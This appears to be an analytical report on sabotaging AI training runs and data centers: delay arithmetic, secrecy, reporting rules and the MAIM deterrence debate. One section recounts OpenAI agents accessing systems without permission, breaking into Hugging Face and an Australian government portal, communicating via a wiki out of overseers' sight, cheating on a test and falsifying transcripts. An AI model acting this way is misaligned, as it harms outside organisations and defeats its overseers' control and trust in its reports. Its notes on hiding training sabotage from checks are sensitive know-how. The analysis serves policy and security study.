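| US Defense Intelligence Agency, first assessment | A delay of a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| US Defense Department, July | A delay of one to two years, probably nearer two |
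| Director of the CIA | Several key sites destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |
| President Trump | Enrichment sites "obliterated" |

Politics explains some of the spread in the estimates, since Trump and the Israeli government had ordered the strikes and wanted credit for them. The officials were also measuring different things. Restarting a few hundred centrifuges in a hidden workshop takes much less time than rebuilding Fordow, the underground enrichment plant that American bombers hit. The time needed to restart centrifuges mattered more because Iran's highly enriched uranium needed little further enrichment.

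The second war did not settle the matter either. Zero Day wrote in May 2026 that open attacks had not eliminated the program. Inspectors are still shut out of the bombed sites, so outsiders can hardly tell how much the later strikes added to the delay from the earlier ones. Satellite images show the physical damage from an acknowledged attack, but its effect on the project can be almost as hard to measure as that of hidden malware.

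### Ordinary faults in AI training

To degrade a training run covertly, an attacker would need routine equipment failures to hide the damage, as unreliable centrifuges did for Stuxnet. AI developers have published a good deal about how often their equipment fails. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training a large Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes hardware failures that interrupted training several times an hour.

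Companies can't treat each of these failures as a possible crime, but they have learned to recover from them quickly. Meta still spent more than 90% of the 54 days on useful training. When a group of Google's chips failed, the run lost tens of seconds and then continued at about 97% of its normal speed while the group recovered. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported in 2025 that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs had been productive 97% of the time. A saboteur who only caused a few more crashes would delay a run very little.

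Silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong answer and reports no error, is more useful as cover for sabotage. Meta attributed only six of its 419 interruptions to such faults, or about one every nine days, although others may have gone unnoticed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared faulty machines from real data centers with healthy ones doing the same work. Most of the errors were small, but the models trained on faulty machines drifted toward different weights, and in some cases the training loss, which measures the model's mistakes, suddenly jumped.

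Developers have also become better at catching these errors. Google's engineers used to need many hours to find a faulty machine, and then had to redo a lot of possibly corrupted work. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the results, which identified bad chips within minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or roughly one corrupted step in 6,700.

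These figures describe accidents, whereas a saboteur would try to avoid detection. A capable one might corrupt something that routine checks don't cover. For example, a check for faulty chips would not detect errors in the training data. Companies also choose what to publish, and those with the worst reliability may publish the least. Still, an AI developer in 2025 monitored its machines far more closely than the operators at Natanz seem to have done in 2009. It could also return to a saved checkpoint, while Iran had no similar way to recover a broken centrifuge.

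### Calculating the delay

The delay from sabotage depends heavily on whether engineers have to throw work away. Suppose, using invented figures, that sabotage slows a training run by 10% and stays hidden for 30 days. The engineers complete 27 days' worth of work, so the attack delays them by three days. At that rate, it would have to stay hidden for 440 days to delay them by 44.

Now suppose the sabotage corrupts the model instead. After 30 days, the engineers discover that every checkpoint since the attack began is spoiled. They return to the last good one, losing 30 days of work, and stop for 14 days to find out what happened, so the total delay is 44 days. The delay is shorter if they can salvage some of the work or restart before the inquiry ends.

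That is the company's delay, which may be longer than the country's. If a second laboratory in the same country is 60 days behind the first, it will reach the same capability 60 days after the leader would have without the attack. The country's delay is therefore the leader's setback or the gap to the next laboratory, whichever is shorter. The last column of the table assumes that the attacker is a rival state that is 120 days behind the leader and keeps working at its usual speed.

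| Effect on the leading company | Company's delay | Country's delay | Share of the rival's 120-day gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slowdown hidden for 30 days | 3 days | 3 days | 2.5% |
| Return to a 30-day-old checkpoint, plus a 14-day inquiry | 44 days | 44 days | 37% |
| A much larger setback | 120 days | 60 days | 50% |

In this example, attacking one company cannot put the rival state ahead, because the second laboratory would still lead it by 60 days even if the leading company never recovered. The attacker would have to hit both, which doubles the number of people who might discover the operation. If the second laboratory were only ten days behind the leader, the 44-day setback would delay the country by only ten days.

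The 30 days of secrecy is the least certain figure. Suppose the engineers test the model once a week and each test has a one-in-four chance of revealing the corruption. The sabotage then has about a 32% chance of surviving four tests, and on average the engineers will find it after four weeks. If each test has a one-in-two chance of revealing it, the chance of surviving four tests falls to about 6%, and the average time to discovery falls to two weeks. A company that improved its tests this much would cut its expected loss by about 14 days, even if it knew nothing about the attacker.

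An attacker could make the corruption milder to avoid detection by the tests, but then the model might turn out nearly as good as planned. Stuxnet's developers faced a similar limit because they had to keep centrifuge failures close to the normal rate, and Iran's factories could replace centrifuges at that rate.

### Destroying a data center

A missile strike doesn't need to stay hidden, so it can do as much damage as the attacker wants. The delay depends on what the company has left. Suppose a company does half its computing in one building, where it trains its models, and half at other sites, where it serves customers. A strike destroys the building when the training run has 40 days to go. The company has a day-old copy of the model elsewhere. Moving the run to the other sites takes 14 days, and the company can use chips there equal to 80% of those it lost.

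The remaining 41 days of work now take about 51. Together with the move, this makes the run finish 25 days late, compared with 44 days for hidden corruption. The delay is shorter because the visible attack destroyed the chips but left a good checkpoint, and the engineers knew at once what had happened.

Later models would be delayed more. If the company has only half its computing power for a year, and its progress is proportional to its computing power, it loses about 180 days. Renting enough chips to get back to three-quarters of its former capacity would reduce the loss to about 90 days. Its customers would also lose service, so the company would lose some of the revenue it needs to rebuild.

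The delay could be shorter or longer than a year. xAI said it built the first part of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory, but large sites that need new buildings and power connections usually take longer. Replacing the chips could be harder than rebuilding the site because other companies are waiting for them too, though a government could move its most important project to the front of the queue. If Yandex did save its supercomputers, the Ukrainian strikes had far less effect on its AI research than the photographs of the fires suggested.

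The weights and the staff's knowledge would normally survive an attack. A company that has nearly finished a model knows which ideas worked and can repeat the training run with fewer mistakes. Killing the engineers would destroy some of that knowledge, but the survey experiments suggest that deaths do the most to increase demands for retaliation.

Open destruction has one clear advantage over hidden sabotage: a large enough campaign can hit every leading laboratory in a country at once, so the delay is not limited by an undamaged second laboratory 60 days behind the first. It is also the most dangerous kind of attack and would come near the top of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

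### What the lost time is worth

The faster AI improves, the more progress a project loses with each day of delay. If a measure of capability doubles every 120 days, a project that is 44 days late will be about 22% below where it would otherwise be. If it doubles every 60 days, the shortfall will be about 40%. If AI systems speed up research tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a project delayed by 44 days would lose more than a year of progress at the old pace.

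Recovery might get faster too. AI systems that can do research could probably also search for the cause of a fault, so the 14-day inquiry might take a day or two. Repeating 30 days of computation would be harder to speed up without more chips or better methods. It is therefore unclear whether faster progress makes sabotage more effective overall, but it does make timing more important. A month's delay that may hardly matter early in a project could decide who gets there first if it comes just before a breakthrough.

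Researchers disagree about whether reaching AGI a month before a rival matters. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. If the losers can catch up, a rival has much less to fear from finishing second and less reason to risk a war for a 44-day delay. But if the first state to succeed can disarm the others within weeks, the same delay could be worth almost any risk.

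An attacker that fears loss of control wants delay to allow time for other work, such as research on making AI systems safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument, common among supporters of racing, that this research depends on having more capable models to study. If so, slowing the models also slows the safety research, and the delay is less useful than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing, so they don't regard the argument as decisive.

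### Repeated attacks and suspicion

An attacker may need more than a single 44-day delay, but repeating the attack is unlikely to produce the same delay each time. Suppose the engineers find a second corruption after ten days and spend seven more investigating it, then find a third after three days and spend two more investigating that. The three attacks delay the program by 44, 17 and 5 days, or 66 in total, which is half the 132 days an attacker would expect from multiplying the first delay by three.

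Targets can also spoil an attack without knowing about it. Langner notes that Iran rearranged its centrifuges over the years in ways that would have made the first version of Stuxnet useless. AI companies change their software and equipment far more often than a uranium plant does, so an attacker would need fresh intelligence to keep an operation going. The developers of fast16 apparently had such intelligence. They added support for different versions of the simulation software out of sequence, which suggested to Symantec's researchers that somebody was telling the developers which versions the engineers were using.

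Hardening takes time away from the main work, at least at first. If a company that has discovered sabotage uses 5% of its computing power for extra checks for a year, it loses about 18 days of progress, six times what it lost in the 30-day slowdown. It recovers some of that time because the same checks catch ordinary faults sooner.

Suspicion can slow a project even when nobody is attacking it. According to Zero Day, after Iran discovered Stuxnet, its engineers had to wonder whether every glitch was sabotage, and the revelations about fast16 in 2026 gave them another reason to. An AI laboratory might likewise stop a healthy training run to investigate a harmless fault, or exclude good engineers because they have relatives in a country it suspects. At Google, 94% of the suspicious steps that the system repeated involved no hardware error, but repeating a step takes little time. An inquiry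 that halts the whole project for two weeks causes the same delay even if the alarm is false.

An attacker who counts on this effect has to let the target know that sabotage is possible, and so gives up some secrecy. The attacker also can't end the suspicion at will. Zero Day argues that Stuxnet and fast16 were meant to allow time for Iran to return to negotiations. Iran did sign an agreement in 2015, five years after Stuxnet was discovered, but nobody has shown that the sabotage contributed to it. A company that no longer trusted its own computers might have good reason to slow down, but its government might be less willing to trust any promise from the state that had tampered with them.

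## Whether attacks on company-owned AI infrastructure can stay secret

The nuclear sites at Natanz and al-Kibar were well suited to secrecy because their workers answered to the state and no customers depended on them. An AI company has customers, suppliers and investors in many countries, and some of them may notice trouble before its own government does.

After an attack, a company or government may try to hide the outage, its cause or the attacker's identity. A cloud provider can't hide from customers that their websites have stopped working, but it can blame a power failure. It can also admit the attack without naming the attacker, as Singapore did after the theft of its medical records. A spoiled training run involves no outage, so the company can hide only the cause and the attacker's identity, if it discovers them.

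### Who would have to stay quiet

The table lists what each group would probably notice. The entries are inferences from how these businesses work.

| Group | After the destruction of a data center | After covert degradation of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The damage, at once | A disappointing model, and later perhaps signs of tampering |
| Cloud customers | Lost service within minutes | Nothing |
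| Insurers | A claim for the building and lost income | Nothing, unless the company makes a claim |
| Suppliers | Urgent orders for chips and power equipment | Requests to check for faulty parts |
| Investors | News reports and lost revenue | A late or weak model |
| Security firms | Little, if the attack was physical | Evidence of tampering, if the company hires them |
| Regulators | The outage | A report, if the company finds tampering and a rule covers it |

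Insurers have a financial reason to identify the attacker, because many policies exclude acts of war. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia, severely disrupted the drug company Merck. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was a hostile act, and Merck sued. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. A similar lawsuit over a wrecked AI project could bring evidence about the attacker into court even if both governments wanted the attack kept secret.

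Each additional person who knows could also leak the secret. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of talking within a year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 20 people then has about a 90% chance of lasting the year, and one shared by 200 has about a 37% chance. Real leaks aren't independent, and security clearances can keep large groups quiet, but when an attack involves insurers, suppliers and outside investigators, more than 20 people soon know about it.

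No inspector publishes figures about AI training runs like those that revealed the centrifuge losses at Natanz, so in this respect an AI laboratory is more closed than a nuclear plant.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf show how quickly an outage becomes public. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reported failures in the region. AWS wrote on its public dashboard that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time and started a fire, according to 404 Media. Amazon did not confirm an Iranian attack. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* notes that the company first described the problem as a localized power issue.

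At 4:19 p.m. the next day, AWS attributed the damage at two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain to drones, w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reported. Customers noticed the outage almost immediately but waited about 36 hours for the company to state the cause. Amazon may have been reluctant to disclose the cause, or its staff may not have known it, since the fire department had cut the power and still controlled the first site.

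Amazon had little chance of hiding who attacked its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Amazon did not say who was responsible and declined to comment when Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then claimed responsibility for the strikes and gave Amazon's support for the US military as their reason.

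The effects lasted longer than the first announcements suggested. Amazon's shares fell 1.6% in early trading and soon recovered, CBS News reported in *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers*. But in September AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline.

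Later attacks were harder to confirm. Amazon issued a statement about a second disruption in Bahrain on March 23, but w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that the company's dashboard still showed the March 3 update. In April, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government called the report fake news, according to NDTV's *Oracle Office In Dubai Hit In Iran Strikes*. In July, the Guards claimed to have destroyed the core of Amazon's Bahrain site, and again there was no confirmation on Amazon's dashboard (w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026)).

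Customers who have already moved their work elsewhere can't notice new damage, which may be why the later claims were so hard to check. Damage to a data center that only trains AI models is also easier for a company to hide, because no outside customer loses service when the center stops. A large fire would still be visible to neighbors and in satellite images.

### The Hugging Face breach

Two intrusions by OpenAI's AI agents in 2026 show how long companies take to detect and disclose an attack that outsiders cannot see. Both happened while OpenAI was testing the agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI did not intend them to attack anyone, and neither intrusion was a state attack.

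In July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and other announcements, and from Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a test, which they decide not to stop |
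| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service |
| July 7 | Testing resumes |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 19 | A new alert starts an investigation at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its responsibility |

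Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion three days after it ended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that it had informed law enforcement and that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which AI model was involved. The public learned who was responsible five days after the disclosure.

OpenAI had relevant evidence much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. A large company can therefore hold evidence of an attack for weeks without recognizing it. If an intelligence service had warned OpenAI in June, the warning might have reached a team that did not connect it with the earlier signs.

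OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the intrusion by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken some of the same credentials. A victim of state sabotage could not expect such help from the attacker. The intrusion was also conspicuous, with more than 17,000 recorded events, whereas a saboteur trying to degrade a training run would aim to leave very few.

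### The Medicare portal

A quieter intrusion took much longer to come to light. On June 18, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's national health insurance. The agent retrieved non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct the response to the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not tell the affected agency until September 10, almost 12 weeks after the breach. The team emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. The agency confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office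 learned of the breach on September 19.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the delay was because the company had wanted to understand the facts first. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. It would be useful to know how many of them had already noticed, since that would suggest how often victims detect a quiet intrusion on their own.

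Australian officials also wanted to control the publicity. On September 18, the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches later that month. Although the company and the government both wanted time, the matter stayed private for only about two weeks after the email.

Publicity seems to have made OpenAI disclose incidents faster. It reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon credited new real-time monitoring of models in training, which might also help detect outside tampering.

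### What the law requires

OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. American and European laws already require some reports, but they were designed mainly to address harm to investors, the public or essential services.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Would it cover a spoiled training run that the company had discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | The public | Yes, if the company's shares trade publicly and the loss matters to investors |
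| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency officials | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State officials | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Unclear |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | A warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 | National authorities | Only for companies it covers, and only after serious disruption or loss |

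A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 comes closest to forcing a public announcement. It requires companies that file reports with the commission to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Tampering that ruined a flagship model could qualify, but a large technology company might decide that a lost month of training did not. The announcement must describe the incident and its likely effects but need not name the attacker. A privately held AI developer is exempt, although a listed partner might have to report its own losses.

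The government can also postpone the announcement. If the attorney general finds that the announcement would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a further 60. The total of 120 days is long enough for a company to recover from the 44-day setback in the earlier example before investors hear about it.

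California's law treats unauthorized modification of a model's weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this provision would not cover tampering that only makes a model perform badly. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model escapes control or deceives its developer. New York's law broadly follows California's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

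The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act's definition includes deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, but it isn't obvious that wasted computation counts. A broader, voluntary code of practice gives these developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, which could include tampering during training.

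All of these deadlines start when the company discovers an incident or reaches a conclusion about it, so undetected sabotage triggers none of them. Most of the rules also require companies to report to officials rather than the public. A government could therefore learn of sabotage through a confidential report while voters heard nothing, and Carson expects tacit collusion to be possible in that situation.

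### Why a company might still keep quiet

The incidents that outsiders know about probably make companies look more open than they are. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI agents using a German wiki to communicate. The activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had learned of it and shut the agents down. OpenAI apparently did not disclose the episode. The evidence is circumstantial, but it suggests that a company may fix an embarrassing problem without announcing it.

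Even after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders could see. It invited three researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to examine the agents' behavior, and they spent six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information. The researchers said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also worried that harsh treatment of OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

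A legal duty does not guarantee speed either. Services Australia, which waited 12 weeks for OpenAI's email, has been slow to report its own breaches. Auditors found that it notified the privacy regulator of 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Government work gives companies another reason to keep quiet about attacks. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. As more AI work becomes classified, more of the people who would notice an attack will need security clearances and could face prosecution for disclosing it. An AI project run mainly for the military could become almost as secretive as a nuclear site. Kahn reported that outsiders did not know whether the strikes on Amazon had affected American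 military work.

A company doesn't have to explain a weak model publicly. It can delay the model, release it under a less ambitious name or abandon it, and competitors will assume the research went badly. Engineers who suspect tampering but can't prove it have nothing definite to report. The many outsiders around an AI company therefore make it very hard to hide a burning data center, but they would do little to reveal a sabotaged training run until somebody inside found evidence.

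### Blaming an uncontrolled AI agent

If that evidence pointed to a foreign country, its government could say that an AI agent had acted without orders. No public report describes a government using this excuse, so how well it would work can only be inferred. But the Hugging Face breach made the excuse more believable, because AI agents had attacked a company without human direction, and their owner did not know for a week after the attack ended.

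In one form of the excuse, the accused government could admit that the agent came from one of its companies but call the attack an accident. Khrushchev offered Eisenhower a similar excuse when he suggested that the president had not known about the U-2 flight. Calling the attack an accident would let the target's leaders demand an apology and better controls instead of revenge. If Bloch and McManus are right that a denial makes an attack less insulting, a believable claim that it was an accident might make it even less so.

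Alternatively, the accused government could suggest that the target's own AI was responsible, which is not absurd either. OpenAI's agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research computers that July, so a developer that finds tampering now has to consider whether its own models did it. If investigators reached that conclusion on their own, an attacker would not need to say anything.

But an accidental attack should leave records. OpenAI published a technical report and let the outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. The target could ask a foreign government for similar evidence, and a refusal would look suspicious. A government could forge the records, though, so they might not settle the matter. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, but only on a small scale.

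The pattern of damage would also affect whether an attack looked like a state's work. OpenAI's agents moved through several unrelated services while trying to cheat on a test. An agent that spoiled a rival's most important training run, touched nothing else and hid the damage for a month would look much more like a state's tool.

Claiming to have lost control of an AI agent also has a strategic drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues give fear of uncontrolled AI as a reason for states to attack one another's projects, so the excuse would confirm the danger that might justify an attack in return. The target could demand that the accused country shut down the project that produced the agent. A government that wanted to protect its own AI program might prefer an ordinary denial.

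Because an accident can be hard to distinguish from an attack, a government might succeed in passing off an attack as an accident, and a real accident could cause a crisis. OpenAI helped Hugging Face trace the agents. If a Chinese company's agents damaged an American training run, the two companies might share evidence less readily, and American officials would have to decide whether to believe that the damage was accidental, knowing that a guilty government would say the same.

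## The dispute over covert sabotage in AI deterrence

A government that can't tell an attack from an accident may miss the warning the attack was meant to send. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals restrain each other by threatening to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think such threats could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations, because a government that expects rivals to disable its project has less reason to rush.

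The paper proposes starting with covert attacks, but its abstract mentions "covert cyberattacks" while its executive summary mentions covert operations that degrade training runs. If an anonymous cyberattack shuts down a data center, the target at least learns that somebody wants its project to fail, which it would not learn from successful covert degradation.

The paper also says that each side's readiness to sabotage must be "common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack. Yet it recommends cyberattacks partly because training is unpredictable enough to hide them. If the target mistakes an attack for a fault, the attack does not deter it, because it has no reason to change its plans.

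### What the target has to know

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. Nuclear deterrence does, because it relies on the threat of punishment, and the victim must know whom to punish. Under MAIM, a government may hold back because it expects a rival to make its project fail, even if it doesn't know which rival would do so.

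This removes part of the contradiction, since a government could announce that it sabotages dangerous projects and still hide each operation. But the target must believe that sabotage is likely and effective, and a successful attack that stays hidden gives it no evidence of either.

Deterrence by denial is a threat to make an action fail, and deterrence by punishment is a threat to impose further harm. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that denial would be enough, because sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the related objection that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

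To use invented numbers, suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to a government and the project to build it costs 20. If sabotage would destroy the whole value, the government should give up once it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 80%. But if sabotage would only delay the project, reducing the value to 60, the government should continue even if sabotage is certain, because it still gains 40 after costs.

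A rival could deter that government only by threatening an extra loss of more than 40, perhaps by attacking something unrelated to AI. The government would have to know what the extra loss was for, so an attack it mistook for a fault wouldn't work. Covert degradation can therefore provide only denial, which the critics consider too weak.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can influence even a government determined to continue. It would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose safer methods if rivals threatened only the riskiest ones. They also say that early attacks can signal to the government that it has crossed a line. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that attribution doesn't matter. To act on the signal, the government must notice the attack and understand what it is supposed to change. If it wants to negotiate, it also needs some idea of who is objecting.

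### Announcing the threat or keeping it private

One proposed solution is to explain the escalation ladder publicly before anyone uses it. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, recommends stating red lines clearly while keeping response options and intelligence sources secret. Its purpose is to protect American AI projects, but a government threatening a rival's project could do the same by saying what it would sabotage without revealing how.

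The announcement would make that government the obvious suspect whenever such a project failed, which would weaken any later denial. Having committed itself publicly, the government might also choose a more visible attack to show that it had kept its word.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM would work only if the main decision-makers already believed in it. They compare this with the danger in nuclear crises that somebody always fails to receive the message. An official who had never accepted the escalation ladder might treat a minor cyberattack as the start of a war.

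In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger of superintelligence, making it easy for states to justify disrupting a rival's bid for dominance. If they are right, an attacker will have less need for secrecy. Until then, announcing a policy of sabotage could start a dispute.

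A private warning avoids the public commitment. If sent before an attack, it also doesn't alert engineers to tampering they could undo. But the target might think the warning was a bluff, a danger Wildeford and Delaney see in any Chinese threat to the United States. A government that proved it wasn't bluffing could lose its access to the target's systems.

Alternatively, a government could use covert attacks only to gain time, which requires no message. Abecassis reports in his MIRI essay that players in tabletop exercises about advanced AI often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

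Delaying a rival's program may be the most workable use of covert sabotage, but it isn't deterrence, because nobody has decided to hold back. If two rivals delay each other by 44 days, the gap between them stays the same, although both may gain time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think even a successful deterrence regime would only slow AI, because better algorithms and chips will eventually reduce the need for large data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can hold for some years, until states agree on ways to verify what their rivals are doing.

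### Judging a rival's progress

A government can't decide whether to sabotage a project without knowing how advanced it is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments will often misjudge this. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised.

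Arnold adds that a breakthrough could happen in any of a dozen or more laboratories, and faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Spying to measure a laboratory's progress also looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so the monitoring could cause a confrontation.

He worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it. He also worries that it might miss a real breakthrough. Fear of missing one encourages each side to attack early, especially if it thinks the other is about to do the same.

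Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. This is a fair answer to much of the objection, since rivals would spy on and misjudge each other under any policy. But covert weapons may still make mistakes more common, because a hidden attack on the wrong project usually has milder consequences than a missile strike.

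For example, suppose that ignoring a real threat would cause 100 units of harm and that an attack would remove the threat. If mistakenly sabotaging a harmless project causes 10 units of harm, a government should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real threat is above about 9%. If a mistaken missile strike causes 200 units, the government should wait until the chance is above about 67%. Secrecy reduces the harm from each mistake, so a government can justify acting on much weaker evidence.

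### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and colleagues single out AI research done by AI systems without human help as a step worth deterring. Abecassis objects in his MIRI essay that reacting at this point is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A developer might go from automated programming to a decisive advantage too quickly for a rival to respond. It could also advance in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

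A line drawn at a dangerous capability is hard to monitor, because developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do and can make a model more capable after training it. Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. A state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it obtains them by threatening to attack if the rival crosses that line. He would prefer an earlier line that is easier to monitor, such as limits on advanced chip production or on how much computing power a state may concentrate in data centers.

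Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

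The power grid is a weak comparison for covert sabotage. A nationwide blackout would be obvious, and the United States would respond openly. But if a state crosses a vague line in AI research and then suffers what looks like a fault, it won't learn where the line was.

A late red line also makes covert degradation harder to use, because this kind of sabotage works slowly. A government that waits until automated research has begun may have time only for an open attack. An earlier line would leave more time for covert methods, but would mean sabotaging projects that were not yet dangerous.

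### Whether the threat is credible

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks on AI projects would reliably succeed, partly because companies can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere. They also argue that the target could deter the attack. According to them, the US government said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

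They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, strengthen the projects' defenses and hide their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are wrongly judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state would sabotage a dangerous project to prevent a threat, not to avenge an attack, so it doesn't need to be able to retaliate. But this argument doesn't address retaliation by the target, which could make the attacker hesitate.

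Secrecy could make the threat more credible, though less clear. Most governments would not believe a rival's threat to fire missiles at a nuclear power's data centers, but they might well believe that the rival would tamper with a training run if it expected to escape blame.

The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits a state seeking total dominance, and that sabotaging its project would be self-defense. The sabotaged state would probably disagree, and its view would matter most for escalation.

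### If better security leaves only missiles

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that covert sabotage may become impossible. Governments will probably protect their most important AI projects much better, and AI systems could find and fix many of the software flaws that hackers exploit. If covert methods and cyberattacks no longer worked, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes. A state might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced AI there.

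Better security against covert sabotage could lead to more missile strikes even if the total number of attacks fell. Suppose that in 100 crises, governments would choose covert sabotage 40 times and missiles twice. If better security makes covert sabotage impossible, governments do nothing in 36 of those 40 cases but use missiles in the other four. Total attacks fall from 42 to 6, while missile strikes rise from 2 to 6.

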